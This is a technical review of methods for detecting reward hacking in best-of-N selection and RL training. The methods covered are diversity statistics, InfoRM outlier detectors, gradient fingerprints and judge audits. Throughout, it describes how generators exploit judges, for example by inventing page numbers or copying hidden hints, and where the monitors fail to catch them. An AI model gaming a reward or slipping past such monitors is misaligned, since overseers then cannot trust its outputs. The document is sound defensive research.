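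GPT-5.2 matched the final labels on 85% of the pairs, including 62 of the 64 on which the annotators agreed. So it matched on only 6 of the 16 disputed pairs, whose labels the researchers had settled themselves. Its clusters are therefore most trustworthy where people also find the distinction obvious.

The older statistics did worse for two reasons. First, correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever their method, such as the restated question and the format of the answer. On the median problem, the average word in a correct solution appeared in 61% of all the correct solutions. Second, small changes in notation have a large effect on the statistics. Rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0 doesn't change the method, but edits like this moved solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches.

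Lee and colleagues then formed sets of four solutions and checked whether each statistic scored the set with one more approach higher. The statistics did well at telling one approach from two, but much worse at telling two from three or three from four. On single pairs of solutions, embedding distance was the least accurate statistic for all three generators, and plain bigram distance was the most accurate for two of them. Embeddings had been the best choice on the 2021 benchmark, so a statistic's success on one kind of text is poor evidence that it will succeed on another.

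Counting approaches is also informative only on questions that allow several. Lee and colleagues kept only problems with at least three approaches that a medium-sized model can carry out. This filter kept 49% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of competition questions, but only 9 of 1,319 grade-school problems in GSM8K. A low count on easy questions is therefore weak evidence about the judge.

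### Answer length

Longer answers repeat more words, so they lower the ratio of distinct n-grams to total n-grams. Suppose the kettle shop's replies draw on 500 words, all equally likely. A sample of 100 words contains about 91 different ones, and a sample of 1,000 contains about 432. The ratio falls from 0.91 to 0.43 although the choice of words has not changed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses a version of this ratio that instead divides by the number of distinct sequences expected from random draws of the same length.

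Longer answers also tend to have lower conditional surprise per byte, because a language model has more preceding text to use when it predicts the end of a long answer. When Khoriaty and colleagues compared four training stages of the OLMo 2 model, they therefore cut all the answers to a prompt to the length of the shortest. They dropped 111 of their 300 prompts because this left less than 50 bytes per answer. On the 150 remaining prompts from one of the two collections, the score still fell with training, so length doesn't explain the loss. The score was 0.48 in the base model, 0.33 after training on example answers, 0.29 after training on preferences and 0.28 in the final model.

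If a judge favors long replies, the word counts of the winning answers would show this clearly, but cutting all answers to equal length before measuring diversity would remove that evidence. Anyone monitoring a judge should therefore track length alongside any statistic that corrects for it.

### Where post-training loses diversity

Low diversity among winners may reflect a generator whose outputs had little diversity before selection. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* follows three lines of models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. The Think models first learned from reasoning written by two other language models, the Instruct models learned from a broader mix of sources, and the RL-Zero models went straight to reinforcement learning. The table shows changes in mean embedding distance as percentages of the base model's value, averaged over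 15 tasks.

| Line | Example answers | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The paper links the difference between the Think and Instruct models to the breadth of their training data, but the comparison is confounded because the first Instruct stage started from a Think model that had already lost most of its variety. No single stage is always responsible for the loss. Switching off the Think models' written reasoning at inference did not restore the variety, so the loss appears to be in the weights.

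Diversity in wording and diversity in meaning can also move in opposite directions. On creative-writing prompts, the Think line's measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A monitor that measured only wording would have shown a large gain in diversity.

### Measurements under best-of-N

Researchers have directly measured the diversity of trained models more often than that of best-of-N winners. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compares best-of-N with fine-tuning on example answers and with RLHF, which is reinforcement learning against a judge trained on human preferences. Later papers usually cite its finding that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts. RLHF changes the generator, so this result does not automatically apply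 to best-of-N.

In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) used best-of-N to repair model behavior degraded by a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. They report that selection preserved or increased lexical diversity across a dataset, measured as the ratio of different words to all words, but acknowledge that it may reduce variety among the answers to one prompt.

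Their method uses pools of only two to four answers, too few to tell us much about larger pools. The kettle shop's exploit would appear in only 1% of winners at N = 2 and 2% at N = 4, which would hardly change a word ratio taken across many prompts. Even at N = 64, where the exploit would appear in 27% of winners, the ratio might not change noticeably if the exploit used different words each time.

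Lee and colleagues varied the diversity of the candidate pool instead of measuring the selected solutions. They told a generator which approach to follow, then assembled pools of 16 solutions that covered one, two or four approaches. Solutions were equally likely to be correct in every kind of pool. A reward model scored each step of a solution, and they selected the solution with the highest minimum step score.

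| Generator | Best-of-16 accuracy: one approach → four | Pools with at least one correct solution: one approach → four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.0% → 72.7% | 81.7% → 86.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.5% → 54.9% | 69.3% → 77.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.6% → 78.8% | 83.9% → 89.2% |

More varied pools helped, mainly because more of them contained a correct solution. The judge became only slightly better at choosing one. The gap between the two columns, which is how often the judge passed over a correct solution, fell from 14.7 to 13.5 points for Qwen, from 22.8 to 22.1 for Llama, and from 11.3 to 10.4 for GPT-4o-mini. The benefit was smaller when GPT-4o-mini generated the approaches itself. Its best-of-16 accuracy rose from 74.6% to 75.8%, which was not statistically significant.

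### A perfect judge also narrows the winners

Selection is supposed to reject bad answers. If one kind of answer is best, a perfect judge will choose it more often as N grows, and the diversity of the selected answers will fall.

Suppose now that only one of the kettle shop's ten honest reply types is complete, because it also tells the customer to remove the filter first. A perfect judge always ranks this type first and invented pages last. The faulty judge still prefers invented pages. The table gives the effective number of types among the winners.

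| Selection | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Perfect judge | 10.2 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Faulty judge | 10.2 | 11.0 | 9.6 |

A monitor that treated falling diversity as a sign of reward hacking would stop the perfect judge and leave the faulty one running. The numbers depend on the example, but the problem is general because good selection can also reduce diversity. A fall in diversity is evidence of exploitation only if it is larger than the fall good selection would have caused.

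Random selection is the easiest baseline to compute. The shop picks one reply at random from each logged candidate pool and calculates the same statistic on those replies. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how much the statistic varies by chance. If the statistic for the winning replies falls outside that range, the difference comes from the judge's selection rather than the generator, though this doesn't show whether the selection was justified.

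Applying a second judge to the same pools at the same N provides a baseline for the effect of selection itself. If both judges are competent and make different mistakes, both should narrow the winners towards good answers, so a large difference between them suggests that one has a preference the other lacks. The difference does not show which judge is wrong, and in the table the faulty judge has better diversity statistics than the perfect one at both pool sizes. If both judges overrated page numbers, the comparison would show no difference.

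It helps to compare the winners' content as well as their diversity. At N = 16, invented pages make up 7.7% of the faulty judge's winners, 0.5% of random picks and almost none of the perfect judge's winners. Reading a few examples from each cluster that has grown could reveal the problem, provided the clustering has grouped the invented pages together.

Where correct answers are known, they provide a third baseline. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares the embedding distance among all of a model's answers with the distance among its correct answers only. If training only removes errors, diversity among the correct answers should stay the same. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, 83% of the loss in diversity remained when only correct answers were compared. The share was 57% to 64% on maths and 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming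 tasks. On HumanEval, another programming set, it was less than 10%, so nearly all the apparent narrowing came from removing wrong programs. These figures describe training, but the same comparison would work on the winners of best-of-N, though it would miss exploits that leave the final answer correct, such as padding.

### False alarms and misses

A generator can produce repetitive outputs even when no judge selects among them. When Si and colleagues used a language model to generate research ideas in bulk, many were near-duplicates before any ranking. On GSM8K, 16 answers from the fully trained Olmo 3 models had a Vendi score of about 1.3, where 16 identical answers would score 1. Someone who saw only the winning answers on such a task might wrongly attribute their similarity to the judge.

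Watermarking can cause an even more extreme false alarm. The Gumbel watermark replaces the random choice of each word with one that depends on a secret key. Verma and colleagues point out that with a fixed seed, the model gives exactly the same answer every time it receives the same prompt, so they had to add some randomness back before best-of-N could work. Comparing the winners with random picks from the same pools prevents all three false alarms, because the random picks are just as repetitive.

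Misses are harder to prevent. Suppose the shop's judge scores confident replies too highly. The winning replies may discuss lids, power cords and refunds in different words, but all in the same confident tone. Embedding distance would mostly reflect the range of topics. A repeated phrase might not show up in the statistics either. If two 120-word replies share only one eight-word sentence, they have 7 of their 231 distinct two-word sequences (bigrams) in common, so their bigram distance is 0.97, compared with 1 for replies that share nothing.

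Khoriaty and colleagues expect conditional surprise to detect some shared patterns that an embedding model does not represent, but they leave studying where the two disagree to future work. Their measure compares answers to a single prompt, so it would need to be adapted to detect a habit that recurs in replies to different emails.

A paired comparison can remove the effect of topic. For each email, the shop compares the winning reply with a random candidate from the same pool, since both answer the same question. If winners are 40% longer on average, the judge favors longer replies, and the shop can then check whether the extra length is useful. This method only works for features the shop thinks to measure, such as length, page numbers or tone, so it again depends on someone suspecting the right exploit.

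### When a diversity score becomes the target

Developers have also tried to prevent narrowing by rewarding a generator for diverse answers. The diversity score then becomes something the generator can exploit.

DIVER, a training method by Hu and colleagues, adds a bonus for answers that differ from the others the generator gave to the same problem. Hu and colleagues ran into a crude form of exploitation, in which a diversity bonus produced longer, worse answers. Lee and colleagues tested a version that gives the bonus only to correct answers and measures difference by either wording or the equations used. This version did not reduce accuracy. A model with 3 billion parameters solved 28% to 29% of OlympiadBench problems at the first attempt, whether it was trained with the bonus or with ordinary training for correctness.

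But the bonus did not produce more approaches. Between steps 25 and 100 of training, textual diversity rose, and 81% of the rise came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach. Over three runs with different random seeds, coverage averaged 1.61 with the wording bonus, 1.75 with the equation bonus, and 1.71 with training for correctness alone. These differences are within the normal variation between runs. The untrained model had a coverage of 2.30.

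Lee and colleagues then rewarded the generator directly for using different approaches. During training, a second judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, sorted the correct solutions to each problem into clusters by approach. In the main version, each solution in a cluster of size n received a bonus of 1/√n. Eight solutions in one cluster earn a total bonus of 2.8, while eight solutions in two equal clusters earn 4. The generator can therefore raise its reward by finding a second approach, or by writing one approach in two ways that Qwen wrongly puts in separate clusters.

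They measured coverage with Qwen and with GPT-5.2, which played no part in the training and so served as a held-out judge.

| Training | Coverage according to Qwen | Coverage according to GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Correctness only | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Correctness and 1/√n bonus | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Correctness and smoothed 1/√n bonus | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Correctness and 1/n bonus | 1.71 | 1.49 |

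GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than Qwen before training and after training for correctness alone, but fewer after training on any of Qwen's three bonuses. By GPT-5.2's count, all three bonuses led to less diversity than no bonus. With the 1/√n bonus, coverage fell from its starting value by 18% by Qwen's count and by 38% by GPT-5.2's.

This is milder than a case where the score climbs while true quality falls, because Qwen's count also fell during training, ending within 5% of its value after training for correctness alone. The bonus at best kept the rewarded count steady while the held-out count dropped by another 16% to 20%. The likeliest explanation is that the generator learned differences that Qwen counts but GPT-5.2 does not. When Lee and colleagues first wrote the clustering prompt, they found that a judge tended to separate solutions over notation, formatting or extra checking steps.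 They added instructions against this, but the tendency may have partly remained.

The evidence also depends on GPT-5.2 as the judge. Lee and colleagues repeated their measurements with Claude Sonnet 5 and state that their conclusions hold with either judge, but their table of Claude's counts includes only the DIVER runs, not the runs that Qwen rewarded. In one DIVER run, which used the wording bonus, GPT-5.2 counted 1.52 approaches and Claude counted 1.76. The gap between these two held-out judges is almost as large as the drop GPT-5.2 measured after training on Qwen's bonuses.

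## Automatic detectors tested against known reward hacking

Diversity statistics compare answers with one another. Several automatic detectors instead look for answers that differ from the generator's ordinary ones, either in how a judge represents them or in how the generator processes them. Their developers checked these detectors against answers that a person, a test or another model had labelled as hacked. Nearly all of these answers came from generators trained with reinforcement learning, so the results do not apply directly to best-of-N.

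### The Cluster Separation Index

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a detector from an unusual kind of judge. An ordinary reward model can use anything in an answer to predict whether people will prefer it. InfoRM must first reduce each answer to a short summary, a list of 128 numbers in the best-performing version, and then compute the score from the summary alone. Its training maximizes

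I(S; Y) − β·I(X; S | Y),

where X is the text of the answers, S is the summary and Y is the human preference. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells us about another. The first term rewards summaries that predict preferences. The second penalizes summaries that keep other details of the text, and β sets the balance between the two.

When reinforcement learning against an ordinary reward model went wrong, many of the generator's new answers had summaries far from those of its earlier answers. The *Cluster Separation Index* measures this shift:

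1. Collect answers from the generator before and after training, and have InfoRM summarize them all.
2. Group the summaries of the new answers with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points lying close together and doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.
3. Find the centre of each cluster, and measure its distance dᵢ to the nearest summary from before training.
4. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, |Cᵢ|, and add up the results.

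The index is therefore Σ |Cᵢ|·dᵢ. Suppose the kettle shop's retrained generator writes 1,000 replies. 900 are ordinary and form a cluster whose centre is 0.1 from the nearest old reply, and 100 are exploits in a cluster whose centre is 5 from the nearest old reply. The index is 90 + 500 = 590. If all 1,000 replies were ordinary, it would be 100. Because the index is a sum, it also grows with the number of replies, so comparisons need samples of the same size.

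On prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, the index jumped between training steps 600 and 700 and then stayed high. It stayed much lower when InfoRM itself scored the responses. Miao and colleagues repeated the comparison on 16 sets of prompts and found that the index jumped when outliers appeared in plots of the summaries.

They also propose a rule that stops training automatically when the index changes by more than ten times the average of its earlier changes. A sudden jump could trigger this rule, but a slow, steady rise never would, because each change would be about as large as the earlier ones.

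The published pseudocode has another possible weakness. DBSCAN does not assign isolated points to any cluster, and common software gives them all the same label. The pseudocode loops over every label, so it would treat these points as one cluster and average their positions. If the isolated points lay in many directions, their average could fall close to the ordinary answers.

### Counting outliers with Mahalanobis distance

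The same team replaced the index a year later. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, test each answer separately, without clustering. They measure how far its summary s lies from the average summary μ of the starting generator's answers, using the squared *Mahalanobis distance*

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the starting generator's summaries. This distance takes into account how much ordinary answers vary in each direction. If they have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, with no correlation, then an answer 5 units from the average is unremarkable in the first direction and very unusual in the second.

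If the ordinary summaries follow a multidimensional bell curve, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that an ordinary answer would lie at least as far out as the one being tested. The detector flags an answer when this probability is below 1%, and the share of flagged answers is the *Mahalanobis Outlier Probability*. Unlike the older index, this share has a baseline, because about 1% of ordinary answers would be flagged.

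The baseline is approximate. Before computing μ and Σ, the researchers discard the starting generator's most unusual answers so that the rest fit a bell curve better. This makes the estimated spread smaller, so the detector may flag more than 1% of ordinary answers.

A summary with many dimensions can also hide a small change. In 128 dimensions, an ordinary answer has an average D² of 128, and the 1% threshold is about 168. An answer that is typical in 127 directions would need to be about 6.4 standard deviations from the mean in the remaining direction to reach it.

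The tests covered four generators with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. On 15 sets of prompts, answers labelled as hacked had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the other answers from the same trained generators. During training against an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. On one generator and one set of prompts, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the hacked answers from the rest, but straight-line distance left the two groups overlapping heavily. The 2024 index also uses straight-line distance, but applies it to cluster centres instead of single answers.

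A more practical test was to stop training when the share of outliers rose. With Llama 2, this considerably improved the results of training against an ordinary reward model and also beat the usual KL divergence penalty. GPT-4 compared the answers, so the results show a second model's preference. They are still better evidence than a plot of outliers, because the experiment tested whether acting on the warning helps.

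### What GPT-4 counted as hacking

Both papers use GPT-4 to label which answers were hacked. The instructions to GPT-4 list three faults: severe repetition, refusing a harmless request out of excessive caution, and straying far from the question. GPT-4 received the prompt and the answer, and output yes, no or invalid.

These faults are obvious, and a detector could separate them from normal answers while missing subtler ones. If a kettle reply answered the question in a normal tone but cited page 14 of a 12-page manual, none of the three criteria would apply, so GPT-4 would label the reply normal. A detector that flagged it would then appear to be wrong.

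The instructions also don't mention the judge's score. An answer can be repetitive without the judge having overrated it, so the labels identify certain kinds of bad answers, which may or may not be exploits. Miao and colleagues used a gold model elsewhere in the 2024 paper, and the gold score fell during training with an ordinary judge but kept rising with InfoRM. But they demonstrated the index on runs without a gold score, so its jumps cannot be compared with the point where a gold score began to fall.

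The evidence that outliers are hacked answers consists mostly of plots, which look convincing but do not show how many of the flagged answers were hacked or how many hacked answers the detector missed. An engineer would need both numbers to decide whether to act on an alarm.

Both papers report that the method fails on ordinary reward models. In plots of such a model's internal representations, the answers were more scattered than in InfoRM's, and many outliers were not hacked. The researchers attribute the difference to InfoRM's compact representations. An engineer with an ordinary reward model can still use the method by running the answers it selected or rewarded through InfoRM, but this requires training InfoRM as a second reward model. If both models are trained on the same human comparisons, InfoRM may learn some of the same mistakes.

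The 2025 paper also uses the detector as a penalty during training, lowering the judge score by γ times the Mahalanobis distance. With Llama 2 on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the penalized generator's answers in 39.2% of comparisons and the unpenalized generator's in 16.3%, with the rest tied. On the helpfulness prompts, the difference was small (28.2% against 24.2%). Like the caution penalty for best-of-N, this penalty discourages unusual answers whether they are good or bad.

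### Gradient fingerprints

An exploit may leave no trace in the text. For example, if a maths problem contains its own answer disguised as an ID number, a generator can copy the number and write a plausible solution around it, and a reader will see nothing wrong. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines how the generator processes the answer internally.

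Their method uses gradients, which describe how a model's parameters would have to change to make a given text more or less likely. The researchers expected an answer copied from a hint to produce a different gradient from one that the generator worked out. They compute a *fingerprint* for each answer in four steps:

1. Choose the five layers of the generator that change its internal representation most, compared with the layer before.
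2. Add a small set of trainable parameters, called an adapter, to each of these layers.
3. Compute the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the adapters. The loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability given the prompt.
4. Compress the gradient by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix, then rescale it to length 1, so that only its direction matters.

The K-means algorithm then sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. For each cluster, a labeller inspects the 16 answers closest to the centre and decides whether the cluster represents hacking. In the experiments, the labeller was a language model, though in practice it would be a human expert. The model looked for suspicious patterns without knowing what the loophole was.

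Each answer finally gets a score between 0 and 1. If d⁺ is its squared distance to the centre of the honest cluster and d⁻ its squared distance to the centre of the hacked one, the score is

exp(−d⁻) / (exp(−d⁺) + exp(−d⁻)).

A score above 0.5 means the answer is closer to the hacked cluster. The paper's introduction describes the opposite scale, with high scores for honest answers, so anyone reusing published scores should check which scale applies.

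### How often the fingerprints were right

Wang and colleagues tested the method on maths, coding and AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. The maths and coding prompts contained hidden hints, and in AR-LSAT a generator can earn a reward by guessing.

For maths and code, the researchers labelled each answer by replacing the correct hint with a wrong one and asking the generator again. They labelled the original answer as honest if the generator still gave the right answer, and as hacked if it was right only with the correct hint. This is stronger evidence than an opinion about the text, because it tests whether the hint made a difference. It can still mislabel an honest answer as hacked if the generator solves the problem unreliably, since the second attempt may fail for reasons unrelated to the hint.

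The logic questions had no hint to change. GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was consistent with the correct solution, so the results on these questions measure agreement with another language model.

The researchers compared their detector with two others. One was a Qwen2.5 language model that read the reasoning and looked for hacking. The other, TRACE, cuts the reasoning short at several points and checks how often the generator can already give the rewarded answer. The table gives approximate F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged answers that were hacked) and recall (the share of hacked answers that the detector flagged).

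| Task | Gradient fingerprints | TRACE | Model reading the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic questions | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Code | 80% | 60% | 10% |

On maths, the fingerprints detected hacking at the earliest checkpoints, when TRACE reached at most 53% and Qwen2.5, the model reading the reasoning, reached at most 43%. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so a newer model might do better.

An F1 score depends on how common hacking is, and a score of 80% does not mean that 80% of the verdicts were right. If hacked answers are the positive class, a detector that flags every answer scores 67% when half the answers are hacked and 95% when 90% are. The scores are therefore most useful for comparing detectors on the same answers, and the fingerprints had a clear advantage in that comparison.

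Length and other simple features of the text showed no clear difference between hacked and honest answers, so they do not seem to explain the advantage. On maths, the fingerprints also beat clusters based on text embeddings or on the generator's internal representations at most checkpoints. At most checkpoints they even beat a classifier the researchers had trained on those representations with labels.

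### A cluster still needs a label

K-means always returns the requested number of clusters, whether or not any answers are hacked. If the kettle shop ran it on a day's honest replies, the two clusters might be short and long replies, or replies about lids and replies about refunds. The fingerprints can show that two groups of answers differ, but someone still has to decide whether either group is an exploit.

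The labeller sees only 32 answers, 16 from each cluster, and the verdict then applies to all the others. This saves a lot of work if each cluster is nearly uniform, but is risky if an exploit makes up a small part of a larger cluster. Suppose 7.7% of the replies in one cluster cite an invented page, the same share as among the shop's winners at N = 16. A random sample of 16 would include at least one exploit 72% of the time. But the method picks the replies closest to the centre, which are the most typical, so the real chance could be lower. Even a labeller who found one exploit among the 16 replies would probably call the cluster honest.

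A related problem appeared in the maths results, where the detector's F1 score fell once more than 90% of the answers were hacked, around step 20 of training. Wang and colleagues explain that K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so when very few honest answers remain, it splits the hacked ones. They consider this less important in practice, because detection matters most before hacking becomes widespread. But the opposite imbalance, with only a few hacked answers, may also cause errors.

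### Filtering answers before retraining

Wang and colleagues then used the detector to choose training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant, sampled new answers and kept those with the correct final answer. They then removed the answers the detector flagged as hacked and fine-tuned the generator on the rest. This resembles retraining on best-of-N winners, with a second check between selection and training.

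The table shows accuracy in percent. On maths and code, an answer counts only if it passes the test with the changed hint.

| Training | Maths | Code | Logic questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning continued | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned on a random choice of correct answers | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned on answers filtered by TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
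| Fine-tuned on answers filtered by fingerprints | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4 | 36.5 | not available |

The most informative results are on code, where fine-tuning on correct answers made the generator worse unless the fingerprints had filtered them first. This shows that a judge's undetected mistakes can do harm in retraining. On maths, 88% of the answers that the fingerprints kept passed the test with the changed hint, compared with 71% of those that TRACE kept.

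On maths and code, the filtered generators still scored more than 11 points below those trained without the loophole. The lead over TRACE on the logic questions was only 3.1 points, about seven of 230 test questions, which could easily be chance.

### Reward statistics as a warning

The judge's own scores are the easiest signal to monitor because the system already computes them. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport* (2026) reports that this approach failed in image generation. Human experts dated the start of reward hacking to step 200 of training, but the reward statistics showed no reliable pattern that indicated it. KL divergence spiked but did not show which of several rewards was responsible.

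The paper used this test to motivate its own detector, so its authors had an interest in showing that simpler signals fail. The test also covered reward statistics, not the diversity of the images. If the images had started to look alike, a diversity statistic might have detected the hacking even though the reward statistics did not.

*RAGEN* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language-model agents, gives a more positive assessment of one reward statistic. It describes an "Echo Trap", in which an agent starts repeating itself, and uses a drop in the spread of rewards as an early warning. The spread is worth watching in methods such as GRPO because, if all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, comparing them gives the generator nothing to learn from.

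A small spread of rewards does not show whether the answers are good, though. Eight correct solutions have the same spread as eight copies of an exploit that the judge always accepts. The same is true of repeated retraining, where Ferbach and colleagues proved that the variance of the score shrinks to zero under any fixed scoring rule that meets their theorem's conditions, including a perfect rule.

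The alarm in Qualixar OS, a software system described in April 2026, instead monitors for a collapse in diversity. Any such alarm needs a threshold that has been tested on outputs known to be hacked and outputs known to be fine. The second group is needed to measure how often the alarm goes off falsely.

In the kettle example, the alarm set for a 10% drop in the effective number of types would go off at N = 3 with the perfect judge, but only at N = 73 with the faulty one. No other threshold would fix this, because the variety of types among the winners falls sooner and further with the perfect judge.

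### Using the detectors on best-of-N winners

For best-of-N, random picks from the same candidate pools can replace the answers from before training. All of these measures can then be computed on the selected answers, but some are no longer meaningful.

The Cluster Separation Index might hardly rise under best-of-N selection, even if most of the winners were exploits. The index measures the distance from each cluster to the *nearest* comparison reply. Reinforcement learning can lead a generator to write answers that it almost never wrote before, and these lie far from all its earlier ones. Best-of-N can only choose among answers that the unchanged generator writes, so the comparison replies may contain the same exploit. If the kettle shop used 1,000 random replies for comparison, at least one would cite an invented page with a probability of 99.3%. A cluster of exploits among the winners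 could be very close to that reply.

The share of outliers avoids this problem because it measures distance from the average reply. Suppose InfoRM's summaries place every reply with an invented page far from the others, and the detector also flags 1% of honest replies. The table shows what the shop would then see with its faulty judge. The last column measures reward spread as the standard deviation of the winners' percentiles in the judge's ranking.

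| N | Exploits among winners | Share of outliers | Spread of judge percentiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.289 |
| 16 | 7.7% | 8.6% | 0.055 |
| 64 | 27% | 28% | 0.015 |

The share of outliers gives a clear warning at N = 16, where the effective number of types had risen slightly. With the perfect judge, the share would stay near 1%, because that judge's favorite type makes up a tenth of the generator's replies and so would not be an outlier. The spread of percentiles is useless as a warning here. It falls in the same way for both judges, because the winner's percentile depends only on N.

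This good result depends on the assumption about the summaries. InfoRM keeps the details that predict human preferences, and those may not distinguish an invented page number from a real one. If the generator often cited real pages too, replies with invented ones could fall among the ordinary replies. The detector would also wrongly flag the best reply if it were unusual, such as the warning about a bamboo handle.

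Gradient fingerprints work on winners without modification, but they require access to the generator's parameters, which is unavailable for many commercial models. They are also most likely to perform poorly at moderate N, when exploits are still a small minority. It might help to mix the winners with an equal number of random picks and look for a cluster made up mostly of winners. Such a cluster would at least show what the judge prefers, though a perfect judge's preferences would produce one too.

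## A GPT-5 judge choosing among four answers

The detectors above are meant to find answers that a judge overrates. But a judge can also make best-of-N selection ineffective without favoring any kind of answer, because it can hardly tell the candidates for one prompt apart. Eddie Landesberg measured this problem in an audit published in March 2026, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models. Each prompt had four candidate answers, and a judge that the audit identifies as GPT-5 scored each from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with stored reference labels, which he treated as true quality.

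The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Selection achieved 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought.

### Prompt effects and candidate effects

An answer's score is the sum of a prompt effect and a candidate effect. The *prompt effect* is the average score of all the answers to that prompt, and the *candidate effect* is the difference between the answer's score and that average. Best-of-N depends only on candidate effects, because all the candidates in a pool share the same prompt effect.

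Suppose the kettle shop receives an easy email about the lid and a hard one about a kettle that switches off too early. The generator writes four replies to each.

| Email | Measure | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | True quality | 86 | 82 | 78 | 74 |
| Easy | Judge score | 86 | 82 | 88 | 84 |
| Hard | True quality | 46 | 42 | 38 | 34 |
| Hard | Judge score | 64 | 68 | 62 | 66 |

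The correlation across all eight replies is 0.95, because the judge gives much higher scores to replies to the easy email. But the judge picks reply C for the easy email and reply B for the hard one. These picks have an average true quality of 60, the same as random picks would average. The best replies average 66.

The problem is visible in the *within-prompt correlation*, which is the correlation between judge scores and labels after subtracting each one's prompt average. In the table, it is exactly zero.

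The overall correlation combines the two effects as follows:

r = r_between·√(B_S·B_O) + r_within·√(W_S·W_O).

B_S and B_O are the shares of variance in judge scores and labels that come from differences between prompts, and W_S and W_O are the shares from differences within prompts. In Landesberg's data, B_S is 0.74 and B_O is 0.81, so W_S is 0.26 and W_O is 0.19. The second term is therefore about 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or 0.06. The overall correlation would still have been about 0.41 if the judge had ranked the answers to each prompt at random, and only about 0.63 if the within-prompt correlation had been perfect.

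Rescaling the scores cannot solve this. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses a small set of trusted labels to convert judge scores into better estimates of average quality. But any conversion that preserves the order of the scores leaves the winner unchanged. When Landesberg applied an order-preserving conversion to five judges, their overall correlations rose by an average of 23%, while the benefit of selection barely changed.

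### Recovery and top-1 accuracy

*Recovery* measures how much of the possible benefit selection achieves. It equals

(judge's picks − random picks) / (best answers − random picks),

where each term is an average true quality over all prompts. Perfect selection has a recovery of 100%, random selection has 0%, and a judge that picks worse answers than chance has a negative recovery. In the audit, the 95% confidence interval for recovery was 18.8% to 23.2%. Other figures in the audit imply that random picks had an average quality of about 76 out of 100, the judge's picks about 78, and the best answers about 85.

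*Top-1 accuracy*, the share of prompts for which the judge picks the best answer, was 31.6%, compared with 25% for guessing among four answers. This measure treats every miss alike. If four answers have true qualities of 90, 89, 40 and 40, choosing the second counts as a miss, although it achieves 96% of the possible gain over a random pick.

In a simple model, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation between judge scores and true quality. The model assumes that both follow a bell curve within each prompt, with correlation ρ and no ties. The highest of four judge scores is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean score. The true quality of the answer with that score is on average ρ × 1.03 standard deviations above mean quality, compared with 1.03 for the best answer. Recovery is the ratio of these two gains, which is ρ for any N. The model predicts 27% recovery for Landesberg's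 judge, six percentage points more than he measured.

He also proposes a rule of thumb that best-of-4 becomes useful at a within-prompt correlation of around 0.4, based on a curve that relates correlation to recovery. On that curve, a correlation of 0.17 is enough for 25% recovery, but his own judge reached only 21.0% with a correlation of 0.27. The threshold is therefore probably too low for judges like this one.

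### Ties

The judge gave both answers the same score in about 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. If ties are broken at random, even a judge that was right about all the remaining pairs would choose the better answer only 66.5% of the time. This judge was right about roughly two thirds of the remaining pairs, so it would choose the better answer about 56% of the time.

The ties arise partly because the judge used only about 20 different scores. In Landesberg's simulations, rounding scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while rounding to five levels lowered it to 40.8%. The larger problem may be that a judge uses some scores far more often than others. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reports that 61% of the judge scores in a public sample from Landesberg and Narayan's earlier benchmark were exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

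Breaking ties helps only if the judge's scores contain some information about which tied answer is better. On 500 prompts, Landesberg scored each answer five times and averaged the results. This reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

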